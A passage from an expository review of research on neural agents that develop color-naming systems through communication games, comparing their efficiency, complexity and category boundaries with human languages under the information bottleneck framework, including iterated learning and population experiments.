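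Much of the mismatch arises because human languages with few color words separate light colors from dark ones, while agents with few words mostly did not. Kågebäck and colleagues suspect that noise was the cause. They added the same amount to all three color coordinates, but the chips vary less in lightness than in the other two, with a standard deviation of 23.3 against 29.0 and 32.9. At the highest setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 22.6, nearly as large as that of lightness. Small vocabularies appeared only under heavy noise, so the agents with few words were also the least able to tell light from dark. That would also explain why agents with three words disagree so much with one another.

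The agents' vocabularies grew during training, mostly by splitting an existing category in two, as Berlin and Kay proposed for human languages. The colors did not appear in Berlin and Kay's order.

### Telling a target from a distractor

Chaabouni and colleagues made the listener's job easier by having it tell the target chip from only one distractor. The speaker sent one of 1,024 words, enough to give every chip its own name. Success in the game was the only training signal, and a typical pair played about 6 million rounds.

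Chaabouni and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the minimum distance between target and distractor. They set this minimum at a percentile of the CIELAB distances between all pairs of chips. At percentile 50, for example, the target and distractor are at least as far apart as the median pair of chips. A low percentile stands for a society that needs fine color distinctions, perhaps because it makes many goods that differ only in shade. Below percentile 20 the agents failed to learn the game, and above 80 some targets had no distractor far enough away. The seven settings from 20 to 80 yielded 60 successful games.

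All 60 naming systems lie close to the efficiency frontier, with efficiency losses inside the human range. Their complexity runs from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, which is also within the human range if English is included. Chaabouni and colleagues note that the networks tend toward the top of the range for World Color Survey languages, and that English is more complex than any network system. The results held when the researchers replaced the assumption that all chips need to be named equally often with a distribution based on how often colors appear on objects.

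Harder games led to slightly more complex systems. The trend across all seven settings is statistically significant, but no two settings differ significantly from each other. Like the human languages, all the network systems correspond to values of β between 1 and 1.14. Different needs might explain why some languages are a little more complex than others, but not why all of them are so simple compared with what is possible.

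### Simple at a price

The agents may have stopped at two or three bits because the game required no more. To test this, Chaabouni and colleagues built other naming systems with a clustering algorithm that allows soft category edges, varied the number of clusters, and had ideal listeners play the same game using these systems. The table compares the simplest clustering that never lost a round with the most successful pair of networks.

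| Percentile | Success of best network system | Complexity of best network system (bits) | Complexity of simplest perfect clustering (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.45% | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| 30 | 96.97% | 2.28 | 4.34 |
| 40 | 95.76% | 2.23 | 4.01 |
| 50 | 98.79% | 2.68 | 3.75 |
| 60 | 96.97% | 2.17 | 3.44 |
| 70 | 97.56% | 2.30 | 3.39 |
| 80 | 98.78% | 2.24 | 3.12 |

At percentile 20, a more complex code would have let the networks win the remaining 4.55 percent of rounds, but they never found one. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the networks' codes stay simple even when this makes the networks somewhat less successful. However, winning those remaining rounds would have required another 2.89 bits of complexity, more than the total complexity of the networks' code.

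The comparison also puts the networks at somewhat of a disadvantage. The clusterings had an ideal listener, with exact information about how the speaker used each word. The networks had a learned listener with a hidden layer of 5 units, so some of the lost rounds may be due to the listener rather than to having too few words. In the few cases where a clustering did only about as well as the networks, the clustering was simpler on average. The networks' codes are therefore simple compared with perfect codes, but not as simple as their own success rate would allow.

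### Words that blend

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the codes stayed simple because the channel was discrete, meaning each message was one symbol from a fixed set. A channel that carries continuous vectors could convey far more detail. The idea came from *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), in which most of the same researchers had studied simpler games. To test it on colors, they needed to vary gradually how discrete the channel was, which a training method called Gumbel-Softmax makes possible.

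Suppose the speaker gives three words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One way to draw a word is to take the logarithm of each probability, add a random number to each, and pick the word with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this picks each word exactly as often as its probability demands. All the randomness now sits in the added numbers, and the only step that isn't smooth is picking the highest total. Gumbel-Softmax replaces that step with a weighted blend of all the words:

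$$y_i=\frac{\left(p_i\,e^{g_i}\right)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \left(p_j\,e^{g_j}\right)^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$, $g_i$ is its random number, and $y_i$ is its share of the message. The term $p_i\,e^{g_i}$ is the exponential of the word's total. The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the blend is. If the three random numbers are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the listener receives the following shares.

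| Temperature τ | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

At a low temperature, the message is practically a single word. At a high temperature, it contains some of every word, and the proportions can carry information that no single word could. Because the calculation is smooth, backpropagation can run from the listener's error to the speaker's weights, without trial and error. After training, the speaker goes back to sending one word at a time. Chaabouni and colleagues trained the 60 pairs in their main experiment this way, at a temperature of 1.

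### What a smoother channel does to the code

For the test, they fixed the game at percentile 50 and compared four kinds of training. Three used Gumbel-Softmax, at temperatures of 1, 5 and 10. The fourth used a version of REINFORCE in which the speaker sends discrete words throughout training and learns by trial and error, while the listener learns by ordinary backpropagation. More discrete training fails more often, so they started with 180 pairs of agents for REINFORCE and 60 for each temperature.

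REINFORCE gave the simplest codes, even though its training included a bonus for varied word choice, which is commonly used to help agents learn and, if anything, favors complex codes. With Gumbel-Softmax, codes became more complex and less efficient as the temperature rose, and at a temperature of 10 they fell well short of the frontier. This rise in complexity is cleaner evidence than the comparison with REINFORCE, because only the temperature changes, whereas the two methods differ in more than discreteness.

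Facebook AI's *AI names colors much as humans do* (2021), a summary for general readers, describes the outcome in stronger terms, saying that agents that exchanged continuous symbols still won the game, but with highly inefficient codes. That is right for temperatures up to 10, but Chaabouni and colleagues add in the paper that agents rarely succeed above 10. The agents also used continuous messages only in training. The researchers scored codes made of single words in every condition, so the experiment compares discrete languages that developed over channels that differed in how continuous they were. It doesn't include a language made of continuous signals, such as the whistled one that Facebook AI speculates about. Chaabouni and colleagues propose studying such languages with people, who could invent signals using drawings, whistles or gestures. In some experiments of this kind, people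 began with continuous signals and gradually made them discrete.

Chaabouni and colleagues varied the size of both agents to test whether the codes were simple because the networks lacked capacity. The standard speaker had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and 330 colors to name. The listener's size made no significant difference to the complexity of the codes. The speaker's size mattered only with a discrete channel, where larger speakers developed simpler codes. If a lack of capacity were keeping the codes simple, larger speakers should have developed more complex ones, so the result rules out that explanation. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that sending information over a discrete channel is difficult, and that a more capable speaker uses its extra power to play the game while sending less information.

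### No systems with two words

None of the 60 network systems or the human languages in the comparison has just two color words. Such languages are extremely rare, even though Berlin and Kay's sequence starts with one word for dark colors and one for light.

The study's rules could partly explain this for the networks. Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed only pairs that won at least 95 percent of rounds. A code with one word for everything wins only half the rounds, and a code with two words gives many distant colors the same name. But when the researchers changed the game so that two words were enough for a perfect score, the agents still ended up with at least three. Chaabouni and colleagues say they can't explain this result, and IB theory doesn't explain it either. The absence of smaller vocabularies could have the same cause in networks and people, or different causes.

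### Does the 95 percent rule shape the results?

The 60 successful games come from 140 attempts, with 20 random starts at each of seven settings. Leaving out the failures is common in this field, and it makes sense if the aim is to study working codes, since a pair that can't play the game has no real language. But the results then describe only what networks do when they succeed, which happened in less than half of the attempts.

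The codes' efficiency does not seem to come from the 95 percent rule. When Chaabouni and colleagues drew distractors at random, no pair reached 95 percent, yet the codes were still highly efficient. The rule probably doesn't create the effect of discreteness either. Chaabouni and colleagues think discrete training fails so often because the pressure to simplify is too strong. If they are right, the rule discards the simplest codes and makes the effect look smaller than it is.

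The results for different levels of difficulty are more fragile. Even the best pair passed the threshold by less than half a percentage point at percentile 20, and by about three quarters of a point at percentile 40. A threshold of 96 percent would have excluded both settings from the study. Complex codes should be most useful at percentile 20, so the weak link between difficulty and complexity is based partly on pairs that barely passed.

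### How far discreteness explains efficiency

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient color naming does not depend on biological limits particular to humans, and that it is a general property of discrete communication. Their experiment supports the first conclusion well. The networks are not penalized for using more words and make no physical effort to speak, yet they still end up near the efficiency frontier at low complexity. The main reservation is that the networks receive colors as CIELAB coordinates, and CIELAB is itself a model of human color vision.

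The second conclusion combines a claim about simplicity with a claim about efficiency, and the evidence for them differs.

The earlier games that Kharitonov and colleagues studied are informative about simplicity because the researchers knew exactly how much information each one required. In one game, the speaker sees an 8-bit number, and the listener, who already knows the last $k$ bits, has to produce the whole number. The message must carry at least $8-k$ bits and could carry as many as 8. In successful runs, it carried close to the minimum, and was closer at lower temperatures. Codes moved toward the minimum during training, whether they began with too much information or too little. The results were similar when agents sorted images of handwritten digits into 2 to 100 classes.

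In one exception, the speaker's messages still carried a good deal of information even though the listener already had all 8 bits. Shuffling the messages at random made no difference to the listener's success, so the listener was not using them. Discreteness apparently reduces the information in messages only when the listener depends on them.

In these games, a discrete channel removes information the task doesn't need, but it doesn't cap complexity at a particular level. When all 8 bits were hidden, the agents developed codes of close to 8 bits. If the same holds for color, the human level of complexity must come largely from the task, and a more demanding game should produce more complex words even over a discrete channel.

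Carlsson and colleagues later reran the game of Kågebäck and colleagues with discrete words and REINFORCE, and scored the resulting systems with the IB measures. Many were well above the human range of complexity, which runs from 0.84 to 2.65 bits for the World Color Survey languages, so a discrete channel evidently isn't enough to keep color words as simple as human ones. The reward probably explains why. In the reconstruction game, a closer guess always gets a higher reward, so finer words keep helping. In the distractor game, a speaker gains nothing from splitting a category whose members are already closer together than any target and distractor can be.

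Efficiency is harder to attribute to discreteness alone, because both games reward what accuracy measures. In one, the reward depends on CIELAB distance. In the other, colors that are far apart need different words, so colors that share a word have to lie close together, and such compact categories are accurate in the IB sense. Tucker and colleagues' steering-wheel example shows that the best code for a task can score poorly on accuracy, and nothing in these two studies suggests that a discrete channel would make up for that. Chaabouni and colleagues have good evidence that smoothing the channel can spoil efficiency in a game that otherwise produces it. That doesn't establish efficiency as a general property of discrete communication. To be general, it would have to appear even in games whose rewards have little to do with similarity.

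### How human are the categories?

Facebook AI illustrates the study with a three-word network system next to that of Wobé, a Niger-Congo language, and a five-word system next to that of Bauzi, a Papuan language. These pairs are examples and are weak evidence of the typical case. Chaabouni and colleagues write that the networks divide colors in a way not radically different from humans. Their supplement, as quoted by Carlsson and colleagues, is more guarded and describes the networks' categories as ones that "depart to some extent from those typically defined by human color naming". The categories can differ from human ones and still be near-optimally efficient, because many different ways of grouping similar colors score well.

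Chaabouni and colleagues point to convexity as the main similarity. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) confirm in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* that efficiency doesn't guarantee convexity, but a simpler reason to expect it from networks is that they learn convex categories more easily. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik generated many artificial systems that divide CIELAB space into seven categories, with varying degrees of convexity, and trained networks to assign colors to them. The networks learned the more convex systems better, and convexity predicted this better than other simple geometrical properties did. Two networks that have to learn a code together will therefore tend toward convex categories, even if no human language puts the boundaries in the same places.

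## Efficient color systems that resemble no human language

The networks that Chaabouni and colleagues trained came close to the efficiency frontier with categories that partly differed from human ones. This is possible because many naming systems lie close to the frontier, and some of them resemble no language in the World Color Survey (WCS).

### Equal efficiency, different categories

In the simplest case, the ring of four chips, a language that splits the chips into {1, 2} and {3, 4} is exactly as efficient as one that splits them into {2, 3} and {4, 1}, yet the gNID between the two languages is 1, the maximum.

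The general reason is that the IB objective is non-convex, which here refers to the objective, not the shape of color categories. In a convex minimization problem, a blend of two equally good solutions is at least as good as either, so there is only one valley and small improvements lead to its bottom. The IB objective lacks this property because it subtracts a multiple of accuracy from complexity. Both are convex functions of the naming probabilities, but their difference can have many valleys.

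In the ring example, the problem appears when a speaker tosses a coin before each word to choose between the two languages. Suppose the same word names chips 1 and 2 in one language and chips 2 and 3 in the other. Chip 2 then always gets that word, chip 4 always gets the other word, and chips 1 and 3 get each word half the time.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Objective at β = 4 |
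|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| {2, 3} and {4, 1} | 1 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| Coin-toss blend | 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Lower values are better, so the blend is worse than both languages it combines. A community that drifted from one split to the other by this route would have to use a worse language on the way.

### Eight hundred random systems

Real color space is lopsided, so exact ties like this one are unlikely there. Near-ties are enough, though, since human languages themselves fall short of the frontier by 0.18 bit on average. To see how common such systems are, Carlsson and colleagues generated them at random. Each word gets a prototype, which is a chip drawn at random from the palette, and the speaker favors words whose prototypes are close to the color:

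$$S(w|c)\propto \exp\left(-\eta\,\lVert x_c-x_w\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $x_c$ and $x_w$ are the positions of the chip and the prototype in CIELAB, and $\eta$ controls how sharp the category edges are. If a chip is 20 units from one prototype and 30 from another, and there are no other words, the speaker uses the nearer word 62 percent of the time with $\eta$ = 0.001 and 92 percent of the time with $\eta$ = 0.005. Carlsson and colleagues drew one value of $\eta$ from this range for each system. They made 100 systems for each vocabulary size from 3 to 10 and kept only those with a complexity in the WCS range.

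All 800 systems lie close to the frontier, with a median efficiency loss of 0.09 bit, and they tend to be more efficient than the WCS languages. The need distribution can't explain this advantage, because Carlsson and colleagues used the one that researchers had inferred from human naming data, which should, if anything, favor the human languages.

The shapes of the categories probably explain why these random systems do so well. In an optimal system, the probability of a word falls off exponentially with the divergence between the speaker's meaning and the meaning the listener infers from the word. If the inferred meaning is a round Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ centered on the prototype, the divergence is roughly $\lVert x_c-x_w\rVert^2/2s^2$ plus a constant. When all words have the same $s$ and are equally frequent, the optimality condition becomes the formula above, with $\eta=\beta/2s^2$.

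At a β of 1.03, the human average, Carlsson and colleagues' values of $\eta$ correspond to blobs with standard deviations of about 10 to 23 CIELAB units, a reasonable spread for a color word. Their random systems therefore have nearly the form that an optimal system must have, wherever the prototypes fall. A random system whose words differ in how widely they spread lacks this form and may be less efficient.

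Noise may also explain some of the human languages' disadvantage. Accidental disagreements among a language's few surveyed speakers raise its measured complexity without conveying more information to a listener. The random systems lack this noise because a formula generates them. They aren't necessarily better languages, then, but the argument only requires them to be about as efficient as human ones.

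### How many are unlike human languages?

Carlsson and colleagues measured the gNID from each random system to the nearest WCS language. To set a cutoff for calling a system dissimilar, they paired each of three languages (Bété and Dyimini of Ivory Coast, and Colorado, also called Tsafiki, of Ecuador) with a random system. Each random system had about the same complexity as its paired language but divided the colors differently, and no other WCS language was closer to it. The smallest gNID among the three pairs, 0.29, became the cutoff.

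By that standard, 302 of the 800 systems (38 percent) are unlike every language in the WCS. Their complexity ranges from 0.86 to 2.26 bits, which covers most of the range of human languages.

Three examples are weak support for the cutoff, and a higher cutoff would give a lower percentage. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that human languages have an average gNID of 0.18 from their optimal counterparts, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A distance of 0.29 is about one standard deviation above that average, so a fair number of human languages are probably as far from the theory's prediction as some of these systems are from a human language. However, each random system was compared with 110 languages and was not close to any of them. The dissimilar systems' average gNID to the nearest language is 0.38, well above the cutoff.

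The percentage also depends on how the random systems were generated and which languages they were compared with. The WCS covers 110 of the world's several thousand languages, so some of the 302 systems may resemble a language that nobody surveyed.

The efficiency finding depends less on the cutoff than the 38 percent figure does. Moving the cutoff would reclassify some borderline systems, but all 800 lie near the frontier, so whichever ones count as dissimilar will be efficient. As a group, the dissimilar systems are more efficient than the WCS languages. They are also marginally more efficient than the random systems that do resemble a WCS language, so resembling a human language brings no gain in efficiency within this family.

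### Why the rotation test doesn't exclude them

Zaslavsky and colleagues used the rotation test to check that the IB standard isn't too permissive, and 93 percent of languages beat all their rotated variants. That result is compatible with the random systems because the test compares each language only with rotated copies of itself. It can show that a language's layout suits its position on the hue circle, but it doesn't compare that layout with different ones.

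The rotated copies are also at a disadvantage. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, point out that shifting labels along the hue axis of the chart moves them unevenly in CIELAB, so the categories change shape in the space that researchers use to measure efficiency. This unevenness gives the test its power, but it also means that the rotated copies contain categories shaped for another part of color space. Carlsson and colleagues built their systems directly in CIELAB, which makes them stronger competitors.

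### Convex categories

Some further property may distinguish human languages from other efficient color systems. The WCS categories score high on convexity, but that property is probably not enough, because categories built around prototypes should also be convex, whether or not they resemble human ones.

Carlsson and colleagues checked this and added a set of systems designed to be convex and unlike human ones. These systems divide the chart by hue alone into 3 to 10 vertical stripes of roughly equal size. In a four-word system, each word covers about a quarter of the hue columns from top to bottom, so a word that includes red also includes pale pink and dark maroon. The random systems and the hue stripes were slightly more convex than the human languages, again perhaps because of noise in the human data.

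The hue stripes are not especially efficient. Light and dark versions of one hue are far apart in CIELAB, so a listener who hears a stripe's name still has little idea of the color. Convexity therefore fails as a description of human color words, because it admits both efficient systems that aren't human-like and systems that aren't efficient.

Imel and Zaslavsky showed the second failure more clearly by searching for the worst convex systems. One of their two methods starts from a few randomly chosen chips and assigns every other chip to the nearest of them, which always yields convex categories. It then repeatedly swaps the chosen chips for others that make the system less accurate. Together, the methods produced 971,525 perfectly convex systems with 3 to 17 categories, many of them far below the frontier. Because the search was for bad systems, the count doesn't show how common they are.

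They also proved that an optimal system need not be convex. In their example, a speaker tells a friend either to walk straight, which could mean forward or backward, or to turn, which could mean left or right. If the difference between forward and backward doesn't matter, the speaker's meanings for the two are identical, and an optimal speaker uses the same word for both. That category isn't convex, because left and right lie between forward and backward on the circle of directions. The example depends on measuring convexity on a circle where forward and backward are separate points, even though their meanings are identical. In color naming, both convexity and meanings are based on CIELAB, and the optimal systems are mostly convex, with occasional small violations.

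Convexity is also a poor way to distinguish real languages from their rotations. Only 13 percent of WCS languages are more convex than all their rotated variants. When Imel and Zaslavsky trained classifiers to pick the real language out of a pair, efficiency alone gave nearly perfect results, and adding convexity barely helped. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because efficiency was calculated from the full naming probabilities and convexity from only the most common word for each chip.

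They conclude from this that efficiency may be enough to characterize human color naming, without also requiring convexity. The evidence supports that conclusion only when the alternatives are rotations. A classifier that picked the more efficient system as the human one would be wrong more than half the time when comparing a WCS language with one of Carlsson and colleagues' dissimilar systems.

The more modest claim that efficient color systems tend to be convex does hold up. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld compared optimal and human systems with versions in which they had shuffled the naming probabilities among some of the color chips. Using a measure of convexity that allows for soft categories, they found a correlation of 0.30 between convexity and closeness to the efficiency frontier. This correlation is weak, especially since shuffling would be expected to reduce both convexity and efficiency.

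They then used toy worlds with eleven items in a row to see what the link depends on. When speakers needed all items equally often, the correlation was 0.93. When the two end items made up 91 percent of the need, it dropped to 0.29. When the two ends also had the same meaning, it was −0.95, because the efficient choice was then to use one word for both, much as with walking forward and backward. So even the tendency toward convexity depends on what speakers need to talk about, as well as on efficiency.

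### Ease of learning

Each generation has to learn its language, so perhaps human color systems are the ones that are easy to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2020), in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, argue that properties shared by the world's languages reflect simplicity, measured by how easily a learner picks up the words. They argue this for quantifiers, such as *all* and *most*, and for color terms, where their evidence is that neural networks learn convex systems better than non-convex ones.

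That may well explain why human categories are convex, but if other convex systems are just as easy to learn, it can't explain why human categories have the boundaries they do. Carlsson and colleagues tested whether they are by training a new speaker network on 300 color-word pairs drawn from a naming system and measuring the gNID between the system it learned and the original. Because some chips are drawn more than once, the network sees fewer than 200 of the 330 chips on average and has to generalize to the rest. The networks learned the random systems and the hue stripes at least as well as the human languages.

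The learner in this test was a small network with 25 hidden units, trained once. A person might find some of these systems harder than others, and a preference too slight to notice in one learner could still add up over many learners. Gärdenfors and Jäger, who both defended convexity as a feature of color terms, told Carlsson and colleagues that they were comfortable treating convexity as necessary but not sufficient. Ease of learning, at least in a single generation, also seems to be necessary but not sufficient.

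### From efficiency to shared categories

Many color systems are still inefficient. The hue stripes do poorly, and scrambled systems do worse. If a trained agent's color words lie near the frontier, it is safe to infer that they mostly group colors that are close together in CIELAB, but not where the boundaries fall or that any of the words has a close equivalent in English or another language.

The inference from efficiency to human resemblance would be stronger for a code exactly on the frontier, because the optimal systems resemble human languages, except at three terms. But agents and people only come close to the frontier, and systems that close can still differ greatly from human languages. The dissimilar random systems have a median loss of 0.09 bit, half the average for human languages, yet their mean gNID from the nearest human language is 0.38. An efficiency score therefore can't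 replace a direct comparison of categories.

Carlsson and colleagues drew these systems from a formula, whereas training may favor some efficient systems over others, so 38 percent is not the chance that a trained agent will end up with unfamiliar categories. For instance, the dissimilar systems move closer to human languages when they are passed down through generations of communicating agents. An explanation of why agents develop human-like color words therefore has to include what led them to those words instead of the many equally efficient alternatives.

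## Color words passed down generations of agents

Passing color words from one generation of agents to the next might make the words more like human ones. When people passed made-up color words down a chain, the words came to resemble those of real languages, but the people all spoke English. Neural networks with random starting weights have no prior language, so Carlsson and colleagues built chains of networks instead. The networks also used the words to communicate, which the people did not.

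### Three phases in each generation

The method, called neural iterated learning, comes from *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020). Each generation has one speaker and one listener, both starting with new random weights, and goes through three phases:

1. **Learning.** The speaker trains on 300 color-word pairs that the previous speaker produced. The listener then learns from the new speaker by playing the reconstruction game of Kågebäck and colleagues, in which it guesses a color from a word and earns more the closer it gets. Only the listener's weights change.
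2. **Interaction.** The two agents keep playing, and now the weights of both change.
3. **Transmission.** The program draws 300 colors, with repeats allowed, and the speaker names each one. The next speaker trains on these pairs.

The first generation learns from random pairs. A chain stops when complexity and accuracy have each varied by less than 0.1 bit over ten generations, or after 250 generations.

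A new speaker learns from a sample of an earlier speaker's color names, so words can be lost in each generation. In a sample of 300 uses, a word that the earlier speaker uses once in 300 times on average has a 37 percent chance of not appearing. With 100 equally common words, about five would be missing. The sample also leaves out many colors, so the new speaker names those by generalizing from similar ones, which tends to smooth out irregularities.

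Ren and colleagues designed the method to produce compositional codes, in which each part of a message stands for one property of an object, such as its color or shape. They found that it works best when each generation's training is neither too short nor too long. A network learns the regular part of a code first, so early in training its own code is more regular than the examples it is learning from. Later it reproduces the irregularities too. The researchers measured regularity as the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. After about 80 generations, this correlation averaged 0.20 with 100 rounds of speaker training per generation, 0.94 with 2,000 and 0.84 with 8,000.

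The color speakers train on each pair about 170 times on average, so in their case the loss probably comes more from the missing colors than from short training.

### Learning alone, communication alone and both together

Carlsson and colleagues ran 100 chains for each vocabulary size from 3 to 10 words, and another 100 with a vocabulary of 100 words. They then tested learning and communication separately. In the learning-only version, speakers learn from earlier speakers without playing the game. In the communication-only version, a single generation keeps playing until its code settles. This second version repeats the experiment of Kågebäck and colleagues, but with up to 250,000 training steps instead of 50,000.

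| Condition | Complexity compared with World Color Survey (WCS) languages | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and communication | All within the human range | 86% |
| Learning alone | Tends to be lower, with about 6% of systems using one word for everything | 100% |
| Communication alone | Extends well above the human range | 99.6% |

The combined chains are also highly efficient. Their median efficiency loss is 0.07 bit, compared with 0.09 bit for the random systems that Carlsson and colleagues built around prototypes.

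The complexity result is less impressive for small vocabularies. Six words allow at most 2.58 bits of complexity, and the most complex WCS language has 2.65, so chains with three to six words couldn't have exceeded the human range. The chains with 100 words are better evidence, because they stayed within the human range even though they could have reached 6.6 bits.

Some chains in which agents only learn from the previous generation collapse because nothing restores a lost word. Once a speaker uses one word for every color, the next generation sees only that word in its examples. When agents also play the game, they get more reward for telling colors apart, which preserves useful distinctions.

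In the dispute over whether learning favors simple words or informative ones, these results support Carr and colleagues' view that learning pushes toward simplicity and communication toward informativeness. But the learning-only systems are also fairly efficient for their complexity, even though the chains began with random names. That would explain why Carstensen and colleagues saw words become more informative in human chains without communication.

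The combined chains also end up closer to human languages than the random systems do, measured by gNID to the nearest WCS language. Carlsson and colleagues have good evidence that human levels of complexity in this game require both learning and communication. Their evidence that human-like category boundaries also require both is weaker, because they report the gNID comparison only for the combined chains.

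### Starting from efficient systems unlike any human language

In the most direct test of whether the process favors human-like words, Carlsson and colleagues ran the full method on one chain from each of the 302 random systems that are efficient but unlike every WCS language. The average gNID to the nearest WCS language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, below their 0.29 cutoff for calling a system dissimilar. The median efficiency loss fell slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07 bit.

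Efficiency alone is not enough to make a naming system stable. These systems were already more efficient than most human languages, but over the generations they still tended to change into systems closer to human ones.

But part of the drop would probably have happened even without a preference for human-like words. Carlsson and colleagues had picked these 302 systems because they were unusually far from human languages, so replacing each with another random system would also have lowered the average gNID. The other 498 random systems all have a gNID of at most 0.29, which puts the average for all 800 below 0.33. Random replacement alone could therefore have reduced the average from 0.38 to 0.33 or less.

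Comparing the combined chains with all 800 random systems avoids this problem, because it doesn't single out the dissimilar systems. The chains are also closer to human languages in this comparison, so the pull toward human languages seems real, but it is probably weaker than the drop from 0.38 to 0.25 suggests.

### Most three-word chains find the human pattern

Systems with three color terms are a useful test because human languages with three terms usually divide colors into light, dark and reddish, whereas in the information bottleneck (IB) optimum yellow gets a word early.

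When Carlsson and colleagues grouped the chains' final systems by similarity, the three-term systems formed two groups. The larger group resembles real three-term languages such as Nafaanra, spoken in Ghana, and the smaller one resembles the theoretical optimum. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the human pattern is a local optimum that cultural transmission reaches more easily than the best solution. Human learners in the chains of Xu and colleagues also settled on terms for dark, light and red. The networks show that a chain can find this pattern without any knowledge of English.

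The match is looser for other vocabulary sizes. With four terms, 93 percent of systems fall into groups that correspond fairly well to a WCS language and the optimum. According to a preprint by Carlsson and colleagues, the typical system among the other 7 percent has words for blue and green but no clear word for dark colors, a combination absent from the WCS. With five or six terms, at least one group at each size resembles human languages. Transmission therefore makes human-like systems more likely but does not guarantee them.

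### Why communication alone stayed simple in another game

The agents in the study by Chaabouni and colleagues also communicated without passing their words on, yet their codes had no more than 2.8 bits of complexity. Vocabulary size can't explain the difference from the communication-only condition, because the agents in that condition had at most 100 words to choose from, while those in Chaabouni and colleagues' study had 1,024.

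The most likely explanation is the reward, which keeps favoring finer words only in the reconstruction game. If one word covers two colors 20 CIELAB units apart, a listener who picks one of them at random gets an average reward of 0.84 in that game, and giving each color its own word raises this to 1. In Chaabouni and colleagues' distractor game, separate words for these colors don't increase the reward when the target and distractor must be at least as far apart as the median pair of chips.

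The experiments also differ in their training methods and in how often each color comes up, so comparing them doesn't prove that the reward is responsible. But they do show that agents' color words can stay at a human level of complexity without transmission if the task is coarse enough. When a game rewards ever finer distinctions, transmission limits their complexity. Carlsson and colleagues therefore suggest in the preprint that agents may not need an explicit penalty on complexity, like the one Tucker and colleagues gave theirs, to develop human-like color words.

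### Can learning explain efficiency by itself?

In *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (2022), Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues argue that learning alone may be enough to explain how color naming evolved. They simulated individual learners of each language in the World Color Survey (WCS) and tracked each learner's naming system at every stage.

The learner is a self-organizing map, a type of neural network. In earlier work, such networks made some of the same mistakes as children learning color words. The map is a 13 × 13 grid of cells, each storing a color and a word. For every example, the program finds the best-matching cell and shifts the contents of that cell and its neighbors toward the example. The neighborhood starts large and shrinks, so early examples change much of the map and later ones adjust the details. The learner starts with roughly one word for everything and gradually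 adds distinctions.

On the plot of accuracy against complexity, the learners' paths stay close to the efficiency frontier throughout learning. Gyevnar and colleagues attribute this to learning and communication both depending on which colors look alike. If a learner extends a word to similar-looking colors, and speakers' meanings also blur those colors together, then a good way to learn is also an efficient way to communicate. In other domains, the way people learn can lead them away from efficient systems. For numbers, a learner who starts with exact small quantities may skip efficient systems built on approximate ones, such as a word for "a few".

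They also compared how well the learners acquired different systems:

- The learners did worse on rotated versions of the WCS languages than on the originals. For each language, Gyevnar and colleagues chose the rotation that was farthest from the frontier.
- What the learners acquired was on average more efficient than what they had been taught, and the improvement was larger for the rotated versions.
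- Optimal systems with a complexity between 0.5 and 2.5 bits were easier to learn than real languages, but more complex ones were hard to learn.

Efficiency does not explain why human languages all stay at the simple end of the frontier. The last result suggests that they may do so because more complex systems are too hard to learn. However, this result is partly due to the learner's design. Each example also changes neighboring cells, so the map tends to use several cells for the same word, and Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that this works against very complex systems.

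Gyevnar and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with the learning-only chains of Carlsson and colleagues, where color systems often became too simple. This is probably because Gyevnar and colleagues studied only one generation and gave each learner 50,000 examples from a real language, while each speaker in a chain learned from 300 pairs that another network had produced. Small losses that hardly matter in one learner can add up over many generations.

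The learner also seems to prefer simple and efficient systems in general, since the optimal systems in the human range were easier to learn than the human ones. Gyevnar and colleagues say their account doesn't yet explain why similar words recur across languages.

### Populations that agree on their words

Each agent in Carlsson and colleagues' chains has a fixed role and a single partner, whereas people both speak and listen, and talk to many others. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) studies populations in which every agent both speaks and listens. The populations have no generations at first. Two agents meet, one names a color, and the other has to pick it out from three. Each agent then updates its own network. The listener also learns to imitate the speaker, becoming more likely to use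 the speaker's word when it speaks.

Toquebiau and colleagues measured conventionality, the probability that two randomly chosen agents use the same word for the same color in the same scene. The table gives results for populations of ten agents with 100 words available, after 2 million interactions.

| Population | Successful rounds | Conventionality | Words that make up 95% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
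| Agents that speak, listen and imitate | 99.1% | 93% | 8.8 |
| Agents that speak and listen without imitating | 99.5% | 76% | 20.5 |
| Half only speak, half only listen | 97.4% | 6% | 30.4 |

All three populations play the game well, but the one with fixed roles has no common language. Its listeners learn each speaker's private vocabulary, so the speakers can succeed without adopting each other's words. An agent that both speaks and listens uses the same internal representations for both, so what it hears affects what it later says.

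To see how agreement affects learning, Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents on the color game with different amounts of imitation, then added a newcomer that only listened. The newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95 percent success in populations without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in those with the strongest imitation, where agents agreed most. Languages that agents agree on more also use fewer words, so the newcomer has less to learn as well as more consistent examples. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

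The result suggests that agreement within a generation makes it easier to pass a language to the next one. It doesn't explain the resemblance to human color words, since agents could agree perfectly on words that divide colors in a completely different way.

### What makes transmission favor human-like words?

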